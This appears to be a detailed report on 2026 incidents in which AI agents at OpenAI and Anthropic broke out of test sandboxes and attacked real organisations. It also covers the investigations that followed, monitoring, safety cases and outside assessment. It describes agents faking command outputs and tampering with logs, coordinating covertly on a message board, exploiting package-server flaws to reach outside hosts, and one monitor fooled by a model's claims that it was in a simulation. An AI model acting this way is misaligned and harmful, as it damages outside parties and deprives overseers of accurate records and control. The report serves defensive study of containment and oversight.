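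When Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. OpenAI's claim would be more convincing if outsiders could test OpenAI's monitors on incidents the designers had not seen.

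### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked within limits agreed with OpenAI. They investigated the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their seven questions covered the models, the models' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test itself.

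The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. The decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July were made during the period under investigation, but the agreed questions did not cover them. The outside investigation therefore provides a lot of information about the agents but very little about OpenAI as an organisation.

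The investigators got better evidence because they kept asking how much it covered. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Investigators can learn from such a sample how an intrusion happened, but not how typical it was. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, which it had found with a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

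At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained commands or results that agents had deliberately faked. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but OpenAI and the investigators may be referring to different logs. Before relying on any log, an investigator would have to establish which ones the agents could alter.

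No person could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Mistakes also took time to correct. For example, until their third visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

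The investigators accepted no payment, although OpenAI provided computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their findings. Even so, unlike a public body with legal powers, an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be gentle.

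### Was it a security failure or an alignment failure?

OpenAI draws lessons for both security and alignment. It describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Security specialists in CSO Online (October 2026) instead say basic precautions were missing.

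OpenAI's own account supports the critics on several points. Agents set up the first message board without exploiting a software flaw, because their shared credential already let them write to the server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

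OpenAI had taken the common precaution of making agents use an internal package server instead of public ones. The agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws, so installing updates could not have prevented the failure. A second, independent barrier between the server and the internet might have prevented it, and engineers include such barriers because they cannot know every flaw.

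Asking what would have changed the outcome helps to separate the security explanation from the alignment one. If the boundary had been secure, the same agents would probably still have cheated, but Hugging Face would not have been harmed. Better-behaved agents inside the same boundary might not have attacked anyone in July, but the weakness would have remained for the next model. The security failure explains why the attack reached an outside company, and the alignment failure explains why so many agents took part.

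The description "rare and unexpected" is harder to accept, because more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

### Anthropic's review and the incident it missed

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found that three models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the connection was open.

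- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

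The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed anything, so an operator cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents stayed within bounds.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first review missed this incident because it used AI agents to find the relevant runs, and their search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The omission also led Anthropic to say in July that the earliest incidents dated from April, three months after this one.

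Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them (about 2 per cent), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how many of the relevant runs a search covers and how many of the incidents in those runs it recognises. Suppose each figure is 90 per cent. The search will find a given incident with a probability of 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so it will miss 19 per cent of incidents. A company that initially saw a 10 per cent chance of one hidden incident could lower its estimate to about 2 per cent after finding nothing:

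0.1 × 0.19 ÷ (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

If the search covered half of the runs, the estimate would fall only to about 6 per cent. Rereading that half more carefully would help little, because most of the remaining risk would be in the runs nobody had read.

Anthropic's second search covered far more transcripts, and the four known incidents provided a check on whether it could detect such cases. Four is a small sample, however, and a search that detected only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The searchers also already knew to look for incidents of this kind. A scan for signs of internet access could easily miss an agent that misused a database inside the company's own network.

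Raftari argues that a clean review deserves little weight until the organisation has shown that its transcripts are complete, its logs are reliable, its search is sensitive and its work has been independently checked. The billing company could do some of this with little effort. It could compare its list of agent runs with its computing bills to find runs missing from the list. It could also plant a few artificial incidents in the logs and count how many the reviewers find.

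### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their environment, and they wrote in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In September, the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also attributes the first three incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

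The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing one thing in the evidence each time. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of scope could have helped in that case.

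The experiments also made a result from July less encouraging. Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped on its own, but the same model continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls them one problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures. The shared supplier and the open connection suggest that a common condition made the incidents possible. But most runs in Irregular's tests stayed within bounds, so the open connection alone cannot explain why a few did not.

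METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for earlier, milder cases, which the investigators at OpenAI had little opportunity to do.

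## Showing that containment holds while a system runs

Engineers in other high-risk industries write a safety case to argue, before any failure, that containment will hold. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Security Institute's definition, under which a safety case must show that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". A model can therefore need a new safety case when it is moved to a new network.

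### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is a falsifiable statement about the system. The evidence consists of designs, test results and records. The argument is an explanation of why this evidence supports the claim. Clean test results prove little without an explanation of why the tests cover the routes an agent could take.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the method for developers of frontier models, not for companies that build products on them. The billing company could still use it, and its case could be much shorter. Anthropic expects a full case about catastrophic risk to run to hundreds of pages and ideally to end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

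### A safety case for the coding agent

Suppose the billing company wants to show that *no high-risk run can reach an unapproved host*. A host is any computer on a network. The company counts a run as high-risk if the agent can execute commands and either holds working credentials or runs without its usual safeguards.

The word "can" makes this a claim about what the agent is able to reach (R), so logs in which no agent contacted an unapproved host do not prove it. The claim must also cover connections that approved services make at the agent's request. Otherwise it would hold even if an approved package server could fetch any page on the internet for the agent.

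Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a case a defeater. The company should write down the defeaters next to the evidence.

| Part of the case | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **The boundary is in place when a run starts.** | A script inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside test host, directly and through the package server. The run starts only if every attempt fails. | The agent gets a different sandbox from the one the script tested, or an engineer changes the settings after the check. |
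| **No single fault opens the boundary.** | Engineers switch off each barrier in turn and confirm that the other still blocks the connection. | Both barriers depend on the same address list, administrator account or server. |
| **A persistent agent cannot get out.** | Testers regularly instruct a highly capable agent to reach the test host. | The agent in use is more skilled, has more time or can learn from other runs. |
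| **The list of exceptions is complete.** | Each exception has an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Software compares the list with the live settings every night. | An approved host passes requests on to other hosts. |
| **Staff can end a run in time.** | The company rehearses shutdowns without warning and confirms from separate records that all activity stopped. | The rehearsals take place at quiet times, or a program that the agent started survives the shutdown. |

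The check before each run is the easiest evidence in the table to collect, and it would probably have exposed the open connection in the Gemini tests. Raftari recommends that operators also verify connections during the run and check whether the names of fictional targets match real systems. Such a match was the other mistake in those tests. A script tries only the routes its author thought of, so the company also needs testers who look for new ones.

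Rehearsed shutdowns support the claim that staff would end a run before it did irreversible harm. This is weaker than the claim that containment holds, and the company needs it if containment turns out not to hold. Rehearsals do not support the containment claim itself, because ending a run quickly does not make a host unreachable.

The exceptions affect how much protection containment provides. If the company approves 400 hosts, the claim that containment holds may be true while the containment provides almost no protection.

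A safety case also needs an expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a case remains valid and why, and argues that the case should explain what observations would invalidate it. The billing company should review its case whenever it adopts a more capable model or approves a new service.

### How much 300 clean tests can show

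If testers try to get past the boundary 300 times and fail every time, the company can put an upper limit on how often the boundary fails. Let p be the probability that containment fails in one test. If the tests are independent and p stays the same, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

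By the rule of three, if a boundary holds in all of n independent tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 tests, the limit is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but a boundary that failed once in every 100 attempts to cross it would still pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time. If a company had 50,000 runs a year with one such attempt in each, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 500 breaches a year. To support a limit of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

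Very small samples show almost nothing. On 6 July 2026, three attempts to get through OpenAI's rebuilt package server failed. Even if those attempts had been independent tests, they would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent. (For so few tests the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

The rule also assumes that the tests represent the system in use. If the company spreads its 300 tests over a year but changes its sandbox every week, each version gets only about six tests, and six clean tests allow a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. The company can combine results from different versions only if it can explain why the changes did not affect the boundary. After a test finds a gap and engineers repair it, the count of clean tests starts again from zero.

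The rule also fails, for a different reason, when an agent adapts. If a sandbox has 1,000 possible routes out and only one is open, 300 tests that each try one route at random will all miss it about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). An agent that tries the routes one by one will find the open one within 1,000 attempts. Testers therefore learn more from a few long, determined searches than from hundreds of short attempts, even though no simple formula converts the results into a failure rate.

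OpenAI used its strongest models for such searches before it resumed frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists three kinds of findings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings show that the boundary had real gaps and that the testers could find them. A clean result from the same testers after the repairs would therefore deserve more weight than one from testers who had never found anything.

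### Measures to watch during operation

Test results age, so the company also needs a few numbers that it can update every day.

The **share of activity monitored** depends on what the company counts. Suppose monitors cover 9,900 of 10,000 runs, but the other 100 are long and make a fifth of all tool calls. Monitors then cover 99 per cent of runs but only 80 per cent of tool calls. The company should report the figure separately for high-risk runs. It should also check the total against its computing bills to find any runs it overlooked, since Anthropic's first review overlooked some. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI says it now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

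The **time from alert to stop** has several parts, so shortening one may not shorten the whole much. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since said that it can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects an internet connection (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

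If all these times applied to one incident, the output would stop after almost 19 minutes, plus however long the reviewer took to decide. An automatic stop removes the last three minutes and the reviewer's decision time, but not the 15 minutes before the alert, so the company should also record the time from the agent's action to the alert.

Average times can mislead. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time needed for the alert and the stop, measured under a realistic workload with many runs at once. Timing should continue until the effects end. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator suspends the system and the screen confirms it, but a second agent keeps changing shipments through another service. A team that measured only the time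 to confirmation would record this as a successful stop.

The **number and age of exceptions** give early warning that safeguards are drifting. Ten exceptions from last week may all belong to one project that is about to end, but if they date from last year, probably no one is looking after them. The count can also fall because engineers are opening connections without recording them. The company should therefore also track how many open connections appear in the live settings but not on the list of exceptions, and that number should be zero.

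### Raftari's assurance cycle

Raftari proposes to connect measures like these directly to an agent's permission to run. In the five-stage Proactive Agent Security Assurance Cycle, the operator anticipates how a run could go wrong, constrains the agent, verifies the boundary, observes and intervenes during the run, and learns from the results before authorising more work. Each stage must produce the evidence needed to authorise the next. A run may continue only while the boundaries the operator has claimed remain valid.

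Within a run, software outside the agent would check every proposed action against four conditions:

- the action is on the permitted list;
- the resource it affects is on the permitted list;
- its estimated risk is below a set threshold;
- the run's authorisation has not expired.

If any condition fails, the software refuses the action. Raftari also suggests scoring six parts of the boundary from 0 to 1 and taking the lowest score as the overall result. Singh and colleagues grade claims in the same way. A system with five scores of 0.9 and a network score of 0.4 would score 0.4 overall. Multiplying the scores would give about 0.24, but Raftari notes that multiplication suits only safeguards that fail roughly independently. Both results are judgements until somebody ties the scores to measurements.

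The cycle is an untested proposal. Raftari derived it from the 2026 incidents, so its fit with them is not evidence that it works. Testing its seven hypotheses could provide some. One is that agents will take fewer unauthorised actions when software enforces their scope than when they only have written instructions. Another is that giving agents an acceptable way to abandon a task will reduce attempts to breach the boundary during unsolved tasks, without noticeably lowering performance on solvable ones. A third is that setting stop thresholds in advance will shorten the time between detection and containment.

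The proposed experiments use a test network with no route to uncontrolled public systems. In some trials, the network is sealed but has weaknesses that an agent could combine to get out. In others, the agent is told that it is offline but can reach a decoy network, and the correct response is to stop and report the contradiction. Together, the trials cover both the OpenAI case and the tests with a missing boundary.

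The hypothesis about the whole cycle is the least demanding. It predicts that several controls together will prevent more outside harm than any single control, which we would expect anyway. Comparing the combined controls with conventional security of the same cost would be a fairer test. Raftari in effect accepts this by counting it as evidence against the added complexity if cheaper conventional controls perform equally well.

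### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, in the same month as the DNS incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The proposal gives initial guidelines for technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

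Under the containment guidelines, developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer network boundary using versions of the model saved during training. Using these versions keeps the test agent close in skill to the model being contained. Developers would also test every service the model could access, such as an internet cache, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A rule like this would have covered the package server. These tests can themselves cause a breach, so OpenAI makes them subject to a safety analysis.

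Developers would store transcripts where nobody can edit them. They would also monitor runs live to catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and a priority alert would contact the on-call person and automatically pause the run.

The blogger thezvi summarises the operational part in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Before a run, staff would submit dissents as "pre-mortems" describing how it might fail. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and developers would need to be able to pause it and roll it back. Thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. That seems right for containment, since an attempt shows what the agent will try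 when the safeguard is missing.

A safety case needs an argument for why the developer's practices, taken together, make a particular claim true. A developer could follow every guideline without making that argument. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that meets them could later be used inside the company under different safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continuously try to break the isolation. The company itself still decides whether the combined protections are sufficient, though its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review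 or oversee those decisions.

### Independent challenge

People who write a safety case for their own system usually hope to conclude that it is safe, so they may look hard for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. A safety case can make this bias worse, because a tidy argument backed by hundreds of pages looks more convincing than the evidence deserves.

Supporters of the method reply that someone other than its author should try to refute the case. In the process AISI describes, the author sends the case to a separate team, which either rejects it with comments or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker. Outsiders can also review a case. Six reviewed Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each spending about a day a week on it for three months.

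Google DeepMind had claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers challenged the first step by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened because a change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed, and neither required anyone to hide anything.

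The reviewers point out that Google DeepMind's top-level claim covered much more than misaligned models. This weakens a possible reply that these were mistakes and so fell outside its case. The reviewers also found no definition of "severe harm" and no clear account of which teams at Google would use the model or how the company would oversee them.

Their own analysis includes harm that begins when human error leaves a model operating outside safe limits. A misconfigured sandbox fits this description. If the sandbox has an open connection, a model may reach a real system without stealth. Tests of stealth would not measure that risk, however well the developer ran them.

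The review partly supports the reply to the objection. Outsiders working mostly from public documents found serious doubts that the published case had left open. They also called the case unusually explicit about its own weaknesses, which made it easier to challenge. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment, and did not test any safeguards. The review also does not show that a challenge leads a developer to change a decision. Reviewers of a containment case would need to see the network as well as the argument about it.

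### Assessors inside the developer

Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside assessors that view. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. At an AI developer, assessors would receive any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the reports but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

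Such assessors could check things that compliance audits, including those required by Illinois, may never cover, such as whether an agent's credentials still work after an engineer has supposedly withdrawn them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November 2026. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the other three assignments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. A broader METR assessment of monitoring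 depends on an agreement about its scope.

As OpenAI describes them, none of these assignments involves testing whether the network boundary holds or whether agents have too many permissions, although Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine such controls. The pilot therefore focuses on how models behave, much like earlier assessments, and the evidence about the boundary comes largely from OpenAI's own tests.

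Critics have objected mainly to the limits on access, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams.

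OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems.

The restriction on conversations matters especially for containment, because an assessor who could talk freely to staff might have told the incident response leaders what another OpenAI team already knew in May 2026. An assessor with a fixed list of contacts might never have met that team. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work, and it can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told it. Readers will then know where the assessors could not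 look, which most published evaluations do not tell them.

### Can monitors detect enough?

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, a December article for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that detection is now weaker than containment. Verma accepts that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but says that "we can't contain or control what we can't see" and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

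The record from before the autumn supports this, since Google and Anthropic learned of some of their incidents only months later. OpenAI's newer results are better. When the company replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today. But this test and the September alert both involve breaches the monitors caught, so neither shows how many they missed.

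An operator can estimate the share of breaches its monitors miss by staging harmless ones during normal work, without telling the people who run the monitors. By the rule of three, monitors that catch all of 30 staged breaches could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of similar ones. The estimate does not cover methods nobody thought to stage, so the billing company should ask somebody other than the monitors' designers to invent the breaches.
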